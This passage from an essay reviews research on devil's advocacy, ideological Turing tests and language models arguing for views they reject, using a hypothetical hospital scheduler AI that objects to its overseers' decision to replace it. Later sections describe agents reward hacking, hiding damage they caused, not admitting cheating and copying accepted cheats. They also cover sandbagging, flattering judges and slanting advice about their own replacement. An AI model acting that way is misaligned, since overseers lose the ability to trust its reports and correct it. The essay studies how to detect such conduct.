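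The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate seemed mainly to prompt listeners to think of more support for their original view. That study left the advocate's real opinion unknown, so *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) varied what groups knew about it. Some groups knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed, and some did not know. Other groups heard a genuine dissenting minority. The researchers measured the quantity and quality of the solutions that people proposed. The genuine minority did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate.

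These results are compatible because the comparisons differ. Schwenk's review compared having a devil's advocate with having none, while Nemeth and colleagues compared a devil's advocate with a real dissenter. Together they suggest that assigned opposition is better than none but worse than real dissent.

In the 2001 experiment, a devil's advocate who was known to believe the assigned position still did worse than a genuine dissenter. Insincerity cannot explain that, so the assignment itself seems to weaken the argument. One likely reason is that listeners do not have to ask why a sensible colleague disagrees if they know the colleague was told to. They can treat the argument as an exercise and spend their effort preparing answers to it. Roughly the same thing happened to George Ball, whose colleagues made him their official doubter on Vietnam.

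The bed scheduler's opposing case would resemble a speech by a devil's advocate who is known to disagree with the assigned position, because the panel can see from the rest of the objection that the scheduler rejects the decision. The panel might think harder if an overseer who believes in the decision argued for it. The scheduler's version can still be useful because its main purpose is to pass on facts, whereas Nemeth and colleagues measured how well an argument stimulated other people's thinking. A near-miss in the logs is equally good evidence no matter who reports it or what they believe. The hospital could ask the scheduler for the facts and log entries, and ask the overseers to argue for the decision.

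### How dissent helps a group

Real disagreement can improve a group's decision even when no member starts out right. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups a hidden-profile task, in which each member knows different facts and the best choice becomes clear only when they combine them. Groups whose members all preferred the same inferior option before the discussion hardly ever found the best one. Groups whose members disagreed found it significantly more often, even when none of them initially favoured it, and did better still when someone did. The researchers attribute the benefit mainly to more intense discussion.

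O'Connor and Nemeth (2019), in *Better Than Individuals?*, draw a similar conclusion about creativity. They report that dissent helps even when the dissenters are wrong or the group does not value them, but that it should be authentic because role-played dissent is less effective.

The hospital case resembles a hidden profile, except that nobody on the panel knows about the near-misses. In Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' groups, the members held all the necessary facts between them, so a longer and livelier discussion could bring those facts out. A heated argument on the hospital panel might lead a member to ask for the logs, but it could not reveal what is in them. The finding gives the hospital a reason to bring the scheduler, the overseers and someone who can search the logs into the same discussion, so that the people who disagree also hold the missing facts.

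Some evidence favours combining role-play with real dissent. In one experiment, groups of three repeatedly decided how to divide money between two alternatives. Some groups already disagreed and some did not, and in some of them one member played devil's advocate. Groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less inclined to keep committing money to an earlier choice. The role may therefore work better as an addition to real dissent than as a replacement for it. This would be encouraging for the hospital if the overseers also took part, since the panel would then hear from people who sincerely disagree as well as from an AI required to state the opposing case.

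The effort people put into arguing the other side may matter too. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth contrasts playing devil's advocate for ten minutes with spending several days writing pages about why a decision is wrong and then answering questions about it. Nemeth thinks the longer exercise comes close to authentic dissent because it makes people notice a decision's disadvantages as well as its advantages. This is an expert's judgement rather than an experimental result, but it suggests that a panel should be able to question the scheduler about its opposing case. A person who had written only a token paragraph would have trouble with follow-up questions, though an AI might not.

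### Which of these effects to expect from a language model

Effort probably explains part of the effect on people. To write a good case for a view they reject, they have to look for reasons, and they may find some that they cannot dismiss. A language model can write fluently with little effort, so a fluent case gives much less assurance that the model has examined the evidence. The hospital could make the scheduler do comparable work only by requiring it to search the logs and cite what it found, not by asking for a longer or more eloquent opposing case.

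Self-persuasion is harder to predict. A language model chooses each new word based on the text before it, including its own, so if the scheduler states the overseers' case first, that text could influence the objection that follows. This is some reason to expect a short-term effect, and to put the overseers' case at the start. But the effect would normally end with the conversation, unless the system stored the text in a memory or its developers trained the model on it. The follow-up survey in Gamba and colleagues' experiment has no obvious equivalent for a model that starts afresh each time. The effect may also be small if the model has settled on its conclusion in private reasoning before it begins to write.

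The evidence suggests that language models rarely change their answers when they hear an assigned argument. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) had models answer questions and discuss them with each other. Over a complete debate, they kept their original answer in 92% to 97% of cases. In another test, the researchers told one model to oppose the message it received, whatever it thought. The models that heard this forced opposition changed their answers in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in ordinary debates.

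The forced arguments rarely changed the models' answers, but they sometimes had more effect on the models' stated confidence. One model's endorsement of its earlier position fell from 6.76 to 5.54 after a forced argument, compared with a fall to 6.26 in an ordinary debate. A second model's endorsement barely changed. This is more relevant to a hospital that uses an AI as its panel than to the scheduler, because it concerns the models that heard the argument, not the one that had to make it.

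The social risk of dissent is the mechanism least likely to carry over from people to AI. Fear of retaliation silences some human dissenters, but it also gives listeners a reason to take the others seriously, because people seldom risk their careers for a view they don't hold. An AI has no career to risk, so a panel should not credit it with courage for objecting.

For a model that developers have trained to be agreeable, arguing for the overseers' decision may even be easier than disagreeing with it. If such a model also tends to settle on a middle position after writing both sides, the requirement could weaken its sound objections along with its unsound ones. Researchers could test this by giving a model some overseers' decisions known to be right and others known to be wrong. They would ask for its objection with and without the case for the decision, and record the model's confidence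 before and after writing. They would also need to measure separately whether people who read the objection reached the right decision more often.

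## Tests of passing as a believer, with people and language models

The ideological Turing test is easier to score than the other standards for an opposing case, because people who hold a view can say whether they accept a statement of it. Bryan Caplan proposed the test in 2011. Researchers have since run versions of it with more than 3,000 people, and Anthropic has adopted it as a standard for how its Claude models describe political views. If the test also worked for overseers' reasons, a hospital could use it to check an AI's opposing case.

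### Scoring by agreement

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) recruited 600 people, 100 from each side of the debates over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each participant imagined chatting with someone on their own side and listed three reasons that person might give, then did the same for the other side. Another 1,200 people rated how strongly they agreed with these reasons on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had written them. Ten people from each side rated each reason.

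Before the reasons were rated, the researchers rewrote them in the first person and removed insults. One writer had called vaccine refusers idiots, but the raters saw only "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me." The scores therefore measure whether writers knew the other side's reasons, but not whether they could state them politely.

A reason passed the absolute criterion if someone who held the view chose "agree" or "strongly agree". The relative criterion compared the reason with genuine ones. For example, a non-vegan's imitation passed if it scored at least as high as the average rating vegans gave to reasons written by vegans, rounded to the nearest point on the scale.

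| Writers | Writing as | Passed, absolute | Passed, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 71% | 71% |
| Opponents of the vaccines | Supporters | 54% | 54% |
| Supporters of the vaccines | Opponents | 49% | 54% |
| Leave voters | Remain voters | 46% | 64% |
| Remain voters | Leave voters | 44% | 66% |

Vegans' results differed so much between the two criteria because non-vegans rated their own side's reasons only 4.49 on average, which rounds to "neither agree nor disagree". A vegan's imitation could therefore pass the relative criterion with a neutral rating. Vegans rated their own side's reasons 6 on average, so a non-vegan's imitation needed an "agree" to pass either criterion.

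The same thing could happen in a hospital if the overseers reached a decision by compromise and none of them much liked the others' reasons. An AI could then pass the relative criterion with a case that nobody found convincing, and even a perfect account of the overseers' reasons might fail the absolute criterion.

The relative pass rates are also hard to interpret because the pass mark is an average, and some genuine reasons must fall below it. The average ratings are more informative. Imitations scored lower than genuine reasons in all six comparisons. The gap ranged from 0.03 points for non-vegans' reasons to 0.75 for vaccine supporters' reasons.

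For veganism and Brexit, Brand and colleagues also asked writers what they thought of their opponents. Those who passed had kinder views. On veganism, 70% of those who passed the absolute criterion disagreed that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. But on the relative criterion the figures were 58% and 56%, so most of the difference may come from the quirk that made vegans fail. On Brexit, the share who disagreed that their opponents were ignorant was only slightly higher among those who passed (41%) than among those who failed (38%).

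The researchers had expected writers who spent more time reading about a topic, or discussing it with opponents, to pass more often. They found no evidence of this, and on veganism these writers were less likely to meet the absolute criterion. The measure of time was rough and self-reported, and it didn't record what the writers had read or whom they had talked to.

Brand and colleagues deliberately asked people what someone on the other side might say, not for the best reason they could give. They assume that any view has a pool of reasons of varying quality, and wanted to measure how well people know that pool. This is the most important feature of the study for AI objections, because a pass shows familiarity with a view but is little evidence that the case given for it was strong. The bed scheduler could pass by writing that the previous version still holds its certification.

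Scoring by agreement does have one advantage over Caplan's version. Mentioning the near-misses in Caplan's test would reveal that the AI isn't a believer, but an overseer asked only whether unexplained near-misses are a good reason to go back to the previous version could strongly agree. However, the same overseer might also strongly agree with the point about certification, so the AI would gain little by looking for a better argument.

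### Scoring by detection

Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes an experiment closer to Caplan's idea. Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols collected the data in 2019. They asked 902 American Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Democrat because" or "I'm a Republican because". They assigned the openings at random, so about half the writers had to pretend. Anyone who convinced most readers would get a bonus. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements and guessed which were real, earning up to $4 for correct guesses.

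The readers did no better than chance. They were no better at judging statements that claimed to come from their own party, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. They also judged too many statements to be real. Strong partisans were as good as moderates at both pretending and judging which statements were real.

The fake statements did differ from the real ones. A statistical model the researchers trained on the texts classified them correctly about 70% of the time. A hospital could not easily build a similar detector, because its overseers will have written far too little to train one. It could use a general-purpose language model instead, but when the researchers tested GPT-4 in 2024, it mistook even more of the fakes for real statements than people did. Newer models may accept fewer fakes.

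*The straw man effect* (2022), by Mike Yeomans, seems to contradict this result. Yeomans gave partisans an incentive to describe the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare, the American health care law, and concluded that partisans had only a limited ability to imitate their opponents. The imitations were generally less extreme than the real arguments. Politically sophisticated people were better at describing their own side's arguments, but no better at describing the other side's.

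Experimental History suggests that the difference may come from the issue, or from the task, since listing arguments is unlike writing a whole statement. The second explanation looks weak, because Brand and colleagues also asked for lists and found fairly high pass rates. The two American studies may not disagree much. Readers in both had trouble telling genuine texts from imitations, while software found differences between the two kinds of text, so whether a writer passes depends partly on who or what is judging.

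A reader of the Experimental History article objected that anyone can write "I am a Republican", that a paragraph isn't very different, and that a proper Turing test would let the judges ask questions. Mastroianni and colleagues agree that questioning might expose the pretenders, but point out that it might also make genuine believers look suspicious.

All these experiments used famous disputes. Mastroianni and colleagues think their writers did well because everybody hears about Democrats and Republicans all the time. But few outsiders have heard why a hospital's managers want to go back to an older bed scheduler. A language model has read millions of words about Brexit, but it may have only a memo or two from its overseers.

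### Models that speak for groups

When a model knows little about particular people, it may fall back on what it knows about people like them. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested whether models that speak for a group sound like its members or like outsiders imitating them. The study had 3,200 participants and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. The researchers collected answers from members of each group and imitations from outsiders, then gave the same questions to four models from 2023, including GPT-4.

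For some groups, the models sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. The researchers asked what it is like to belong to each group and made 24 comparisons per group, using six measures for each of the four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 gave its views on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every group and measure. The researchers found no such slant towards outsiders when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

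Wang and colleagues blame the training data. Online text rarely records who wrote it, and when it names a group, the author may well be an outsider. Staff, patients and journalists probably write much of the text about hospital managers, so a model asked to write as "a hospital manager" might produce what those people imagine a manager would say. In the study, replacing labels such as "Black woman" with names typical of the group often brought the answers closer to what group members said, though not all the way. Giving the AI its overseers' own memos and minutes might help in a similar way.

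Later studies also found exaggeration. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), two small models gave polarised stereotypes when predicting how different groups would respond, while people doing the same task exaggerated only moderately. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) found that models playing partisans credited every positive trait to their own party and every negative one to the other. The gap shrank as the researchers removed political details from the character descriptions.

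An exaggerated account can be more accurate than the reader's guess. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues measured support for environmentally friendly products on a five-point scale in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026). Real Republicans averaged 3.73, while a GPT-4o chatbot that spoke for them scored only 3.08. Democrats' guesses about Republicans were even lower, but became more accurate after a ten-minute conversation with the chatbot. A hospital panel with mistaken ideas about the overseers might benefit in the same way, although the panel could also ask them directly.

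An AI that writes a steelman also has to predict how its overseers would react to facts they have never seen, such as the near-misses. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) studied a similar problem. In 2019, 526 American voters read balanced policy briefings and met to discuss them. Their hostility towards the other party then fell by an average of 0.21 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Wali and Tayyab gave five models the same briefings and had them answer as those voters.

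None of the models matched the voters. GPT-5.1 gave plausible opinions at the start, but its hostility rose by 0.50 points after the briefings. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 moved in the right direction, but five to seven times too far, and DeepSeek V3 hardly moved. The voters had talked to each other while the models only read, which could explain some of the difference, but results were similar when the models also saw each other's responses. Stronger models have come out since, but an AI that describes its overseers' present reasons accurately could still be wrong about what they would think of the near-misses. This is another reason for the AI to label the near-misses as its own addition, so that the overseers can respond to them.

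### Models that imitate particular people

Overseers are a handful of individuals, so experiments on imitating a known person are closer to the hospital case. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, had ChatGPT answer questions as people who had appeared on the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. A representative sample of 948 Britons rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers. The advantage was small when they saw both side by side, and it may be partly because the real speakers were answering live on television.

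About half of the imitations differed in content from what the person had said, but this barely affected how authentic they seemed. The participants apparently judged whether an answer was plausible for that kind of public figure. A hospital panel would probably judge an AI's account of the overseers the same way.

People who know the person being imitated are harder to fool. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of a volunteer's private messages to build several imitations from a small language model. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, picked some of the imitations at least as often as the real replies. Seven friends picked the real replies most often. This is thin evidence because there was only one volunteer, but it suggests that the overseers' colleagues would be better judges than the panel.

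In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), friends and colleagues of the lead author chatted with him and an AI imitation of him at the same time, and 13 of 20 identified him correctly. In another ten rounds, the AI and one of his friends competed to imitate him better, and the judges chose the AI seven times. Chance could easily explain both results. Before building the AI, the researchers had run the game with people only, and judges found the real person in 17 of 30 rounds, also close to chance.

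Adding a human impersonator helps in interpreting an AI's failure. If someone who knows the overseers well cannot pass for one of them, an AI's failure to do so is not strong evidence that it misunderstood them.

### A blind test for overseers' reasons

The bed scheduler's case would make a poor test, because the overseers have already stated their reasons and the AI could simply reword them. A hospital could instead use past decisions whose reasons the AI has not seen:

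1. Each overseer writes a short case for the decision.
2. The AI writes one from the records it would normally have, and a manager from another department writes one from the same records.
3. An editor gives all the texts the same length and format and removes any phrases that would identify the writer.
4. Colleagues who took part in the decision, but did not write a text, mark each one as genuine, imitation or undecided. They also rate how strongly they agree with it.
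5. The overseers list any of their reasons that the AI left out.

The last step is necessary because judges can agree with everything in a text that omits half of their reasons. The "undecided" option in the fourth step prevents forced guesses from being mistaken for knowledge. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which tested whether Finnish judges could tell a language model from a person, also allowed this option. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The paper's score appears to be the number right minus the number wrong, divided by the number of games. It was 0.03, where zero is the score expected from guessing.

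A hospital has few people who could serve as judges. If three colleagues each compare one genuine text with one imitation, there is a one-in-eight chance that all three will pick the genuine one by luck. A small panel also makes it too easy for the AI to pass, if passing means that the judges did no better than chance. Suppose judges can spot the AI's text 65% of the time, the raw rate in Wellyanto and colleagues' 20 rounds. The hospital would need roughly 90 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of showing that the judges were not guessing. Three colleagues would have to judge about 30 decisions each, and even then their judgements would not be fully independent. The test is therefore better suited to evaluating an AI before the hospital lets it file objections than to checking each objection.

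Confidentiality is another problem, because the overseers may have relied on legal advice, a complaint about a named employee or a price they were still negotiating. An AI without access to that material would fail even if it understood everything it had read. The manager who writes from the same records would probably fail too, which would help to show that the AI lacked information rather than understanding. The overseers might also leave their confidential reasons out of their own texts, or replace an embarrassing reason with a respectable one. The AI could then pass by reproducing the official version.

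Asking the judges for both a guess and a rating makes the results easier to interpret:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The panel accepts the AI's text but colleagues reject it | The AI wrote a plausible case that was not the overseers' own |
| Colleagues spot the AI's text but agree with it as much as with the genuine ones | The AI knows the reasons but has a recognisable style |
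| Colleagues reject both the AI's text and the other manager's | The records do not contain the real reasons |
| Colleagues cannot spot the AI's text and agree with it, and the overseers list no omissions | The AI can state the overseers' known reasons fairly |

Even the best of these results would not show that the AI had looked for reasons the overseers had missed. The hospital would need to check that separately by comparing the AI's additions with its logs.

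Passing the test also wouldn't show that the AI took the overseers' reasons seriously. As Brand and colleagues say, a test of mimicry cannot reveal what the mimic believes. A panel might still trust an objection more if it knew the AI had passed, so the hospital might do better not to mention the result.

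## Language models arguing against their own view, and how the result is graded

An AI can know its overseers' reasons and still argue for them badly. The bed scheduler writes the case for its overseers' decision after concluding that they are wrong, so the hospital needs to know whether language models argue less well for a side they reject, and whether a grader would notice. In most of the research so far, the grader is also a language model.

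### Debating for and against a model's own view

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, first identified what four models believed, meaning only which side each one took consistently. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers told each model to take a clear stance on 300 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked each question five times and counted the model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed sides, which left 145.

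The models argued both sides of these questions in two set-ups. In a debate, two models took opposite sides, and each had three turns of about 200 words. In a consultancy, one model argued for one side and answered questions from the judge. The judge was always Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model. In both set-ups, all four models won more often when they argued for what they believed.

The researchers also asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to judge which was better of two arguments that one model had written for and against its own view on the same question. GPT-5-chat was not told which model had written them or which side matched that model's view. It more often chose the argument against the writing model's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

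The side that lost more often therefore got better marks. In the hospital, a grader could approve the overseers' half of the scheduler's objection because it seemed clearer and better supported than the scheduler's own half. The panel could still find the overseers' half less convincing.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the pattern may resemble human lying, which takes effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, but they doubt that the comparison fully applies to AI. An unpopular position may simply need more explanation, which would lead a model defending it to use more examples.

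### Why the disbelieved side may have lost

The judge tended to favour the same side of a question whoever was arguing for it. In debates where both models wrote each turn at the same time, it judged each question 24 times and chose the side it favoured more often for that question in 84.5% of trials. Choosing at random would have given an average of about 58%. In consultancies the figure was 77.7%, compared with about 64% for random choice. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior views played a large part. If those views usually matched the debaters', the judge would more often choose the side a debater believed, however well either side was argued.

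Many of the questions make such a match likely. One asks whether a judge should take a large bribe to let a guilty defendant go, and another asks whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have. A model that has to defend the bribe will probably lose even if it argues brilliantly.

The prompts may have added to the handicap. They told the debaters to persuade a judge whose character the researchers had designed to clash with a model's beliefs. One prompt, for example, described the judge as vindictive and in favour of vigilante justice. But the real judge had instructions to be objective, so a case for revenge written to please a vengeful reader may have been unpersuasive.

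This makes the experiment weak evidence that models argue worse for views they don't hold. It is better evidence that a quality score and a verdict can favor opposite sides, because that holds whatever caused the losses. But no people judged the debates or graded the arguments, and all the debaters are much less capable than current models.

Before some of the experiment's debates and consultancies, the models could choose which side to defend. They often switched to the judge's side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with them, but rarely abandoned their own view without a description. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancies, where they had no opponent, than in debates. The hospital's bed scheduler has no opponent either, so if it knew the panel's sympathies, it might tailor its argument to them or not object at all.

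The other result is that, in debates where the second speaker could read the first speaker's argument before replying, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. An objection that states the overseers' case first and the AI's case second gives the AI the same advantage of having the last word. The hospital could keep that order, because it may affect what the AI writes next, and let the overseers reply at the end.

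### Anthropic's test of political even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a much larger test of whether models treat opposing political views alike. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mainly from US politics. The two requests in a pair ask for help from opposite sides, such as an essay for the Democrats' health policy and an essay for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures:

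- Even-handedness is whether the two answers are equally helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence.
- Opposing perspectives is whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for instance through caveats.
- Refusals is whether the model declines to help.

| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
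| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness, at 97%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89%. The differences among the top four models are too small to mean much.

Llama 4 was far less even-handed than Grok 4 but acknowledged opposing views almost as often. A model can regularly mention the other side and still argue much better for one party than for the other. So a hospital that checked only whether an objection mentioned the overseers' reasons would learn little about how well the objection argued for them.

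The figures for opposing views suggest that the hospital will have to ask for an opposing case if it wants one. Even Opus 4.1 left the other side out of more than half its answers, though some of the requests were for things like funny stories, which gave it no reason to include one.

Unlike an AI objecting to its own replacement, the models in this test wrote about other people's disputes, argued each side in a separate answer and had nothing at stake. In the experiments by Migliarini and colleagues, many models changed their advice when it concerned their own replacement, so a model could be fair about health policy and still slant its objection to being replaced.

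Even-handedness is also the wrong target for an opposing case, because an even-handed answer can be equally thin on both sides. The bed scheduler could write one sentence about the certification and one about waiting times, and the result would be balanced even though it left out the near-misses. Balance can also mislead when the evidence strongly favours one side, because giving both the same depth makes the weaker side look stronger than it is.

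The test also doesn't measure whether Claude can pass the ideological Turing test, Anthropic's own standard, because a model graded the answers. A model's approval doesn't establish that actual Republicans or Democrats would recognise their own views in them.

Later Claude models score higher. Anthropic reported in its safety documentation that Claude Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. In October 2026 the company scored Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 at 99% for even-handedness, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026).

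The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, could not find how many pairs Anthropic had used this time or which model had graded them. It ran its own test with 36 pairs and a judge from outside Anthropic. The judge rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. That is consistent with a very high score but can't confirm 99%, because a model that passed all 36 could still fail about 8% of the time in general.

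### What it means when graders agree

Anthropic checked its grader by having other models grade some of the same answers. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar exercise, Anthropic found that human graders agreed only 85% of the time.

These agreement rates are less impressive than they look because most answers passed. The six models' average score was about 90%, and two graders who each passed a random 90% of pairs would agree 82% of the time. Agreement of 92% is well above that, but 85% would be only slightly above it if the human graders passed answers at a similar rate.

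The graders agreed less about opposing perspectives, the measure closest to what the hospital needs, than about even-handedness. Anthropic found that the scores Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the tested models had a correlation of 0.86 for even-handedness and 0.76 for opposing perspectives, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Consistent graders can also share a mistake. Carro and colleagues found that their judge was fairly consistent with itself, and took this as a sign of its prior views. Two models trained on similar text may both reward a confident tone or a tidy structure, in which case their agreement would show only that they share the same preferences.

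Anthropic read the answers that Claude and GPT-5 graded differently, most of which came from Llama 4, and describes them in an appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes passed two kinds of pairs that Claude failed. In the first kind, one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people saw it differently, without doing what the user had asked. In the second, both answers were helpful, but one was clearly more persuasive and had more evidence.

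Both graders had the same instructions, so a sensible rubric does not guarantee that a grader will reject an empty answer. An empty answer from the bed scheduler would be "The overseers have legitimate concerns, and reasonable people could support their decision." This is respectful and probably true, but the panel would learn nothing from it.

### Whether writing both sides changes the conclusion

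If writing the overseers' case made the scheduler reconsider, some bad objections would never reach the panel. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024), in *Let's Argue Both Sides*, tested a related idea on nine models that are now very dated. They had each model write arguments for and against every possible answer to a question, rank them and choose the answer with the strongest argument. They compared this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step towards an answer.

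Arguing both sides did better in 47 of 81 combinations of model and task, or 58%, which is about what luck would produce. The researchers tried two versions of their method, and the 47 include every combination in which either version won. If both versions and the method they were compared with were equally good and had unrelated results, at least one version would win two-thirds of the time. The two versions' results were closely related, so the share expected from luck is somewhere between a half and two-thirds.

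The average gain over chain-of-thought was about three percentage points for the smallest models and less than one for the largest. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy suspect that large models write such convincing arguments for wrong answers that they have trouble identifying the valid argument. They suggest having a weaker model write the arguments and a stronger one rank them. The hospital has the opposite arrangement if its scheduler is better at arguing than its panel is at judging arguments.

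In these tests the models argued before they chose an answer, whereas the scheduler has already decided to object. Later work on debates between models gives little reason to expect it to change its decision at that point, since models rarely switched answers after reading an argument that had been written on instruction. The hospital could get closer to the 2024 procedure by having the scheduler write both cases from the logs before it decides whether to object, which would at least keep the overseers' case from being an afterthought.

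### Passing a check without doing the task

An AI that writes an empty opposing case to satisfy a rule is reward hacking, which means passing the checks on a task while defeating the task's purpose. Developers already see this in other work done by agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. The name comes from training, where a model receives a reward for results that pass.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing the share of runs in which AI agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* averages this share over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%.

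Cheating rates also vary widely between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so the hospital would need results for the exact version that runs its scheduler, and new results after every update.

In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, which resembles the hospital's problem, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, though only the agent could have explained the damage. Anyone who checked only the free space would have thought the task had succeeded.

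*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the same behaviour in every one of the institute's capability evaluations, so a model that appears to have a skill may only have exploited the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%.

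The hospital can't rely on asking the scheduler whether it complied. CyberScoop reports that the models in AISI's study failed to acknowledge their cheating, and that when users challenged them, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. More capable models were no more likely to cheat. The researchers attribute the behaviour to how developers train and align models, which is mildly encouraging because developers can change those methods.

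Cheating can also spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

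A hospital with several AI systems might give them an archive of successful objections as examples. If some of those objections had passed with a token opposing case, the other systems would learn from the archive to write token cases too. Marking the bad examples as failures might not help much, because Vaid found that most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

All of these studies concern tasks such as coding and cybersecurity, where a test checks the agent's work, so they do not show how often a model would write a hollow argument. The problem may be worse in writing, because judging the strength of an argument is more subjective than checking whether a program runs.

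They also don't address sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. The scheduler could know about the near-misses, understand their importance and still write a weak case for its overseers. Nobody could tell from the text alone whether it had done this or had honestly failed to find a better case. To tell the difference, the hospital would have to know what the scheduler can do when it tries.

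### Approval by the overseers

The hospital has at least four ways to check an opposing case. The easiest is to ask the overseers whether they accept it, since they are the best judges of whether the scheduler has stated their reasons correctly. A blind comparison with cases they wrote themselves would make their judgement more reliable.

But as under Rapoport's rules, the overseers would approve a case that left out the near-misses. Grading the scheduler by their approval also rewards it for pleasing them. The models in Carro and colleagues' experiment often took the side they thought their judge would like, and a model with that habit might learn to write a flattering summary that leaves out anything awkward. For example, the strongest argument for going back to the previous version might be that the overseers approved the current one without proper testing. That argument supports their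 decision, but they may not want the panel to read it.

Overseers who approve dozens of these summaries will probably start to skim them. The hospital could check for this by occasionally leaving one of the overseers' reasons out of a summary and seeing whether they object.

### A score against a rubric

A grading model can apply written criteria to every objection in seconds. It can reliably catch an opposing case that is missing, much shorter than the AI's own argument, or full of slanted wording that overseers might not notice.

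Without the logs, the grader has no more information than the panel. It could give high marks to a well-written paragraph about the certification, just as GPT-5-chat preferred the arguments that models had written against their own beliefs. Anthropic found that some graders also pass answers with no content.

Scores become less meaningful once they have consequences. If developers train the scheduler to get high marks, it will learn to produce whatever the grader rewards, including what the grader rewards by mistake. Repeated attempts have a similar effect even without training. If a grader wrongly passes a hollow opposing case one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, a scheduler that keeps rewriting and resubmitting has a better than even chance of having one passed by the seventh attempt. The hospital should limit the number of attempts and show the panel the rejected drafts.

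A rubric would be more useful if graders could check its criteria against records. They could check whether each claim cites a log entry that supports it, whether the scheduler searched the safety logs as well as the waiting times, and whether it separated the overseers' reasons from its own additions. A vague paragraph about legitimate concerns would fail, but passing all three checks would not prove that the case was strong.

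### A second model that looks for a stronger argument

The hospital could give a second model the same logs and ask it to find a better argument for the overseers' decision than any in the objection. If the second model found the near-misses, the panel could read those log entries and see the problem for itself. If it found nothing, that would prove less, because nobody can show that a better argument doesn't exist.

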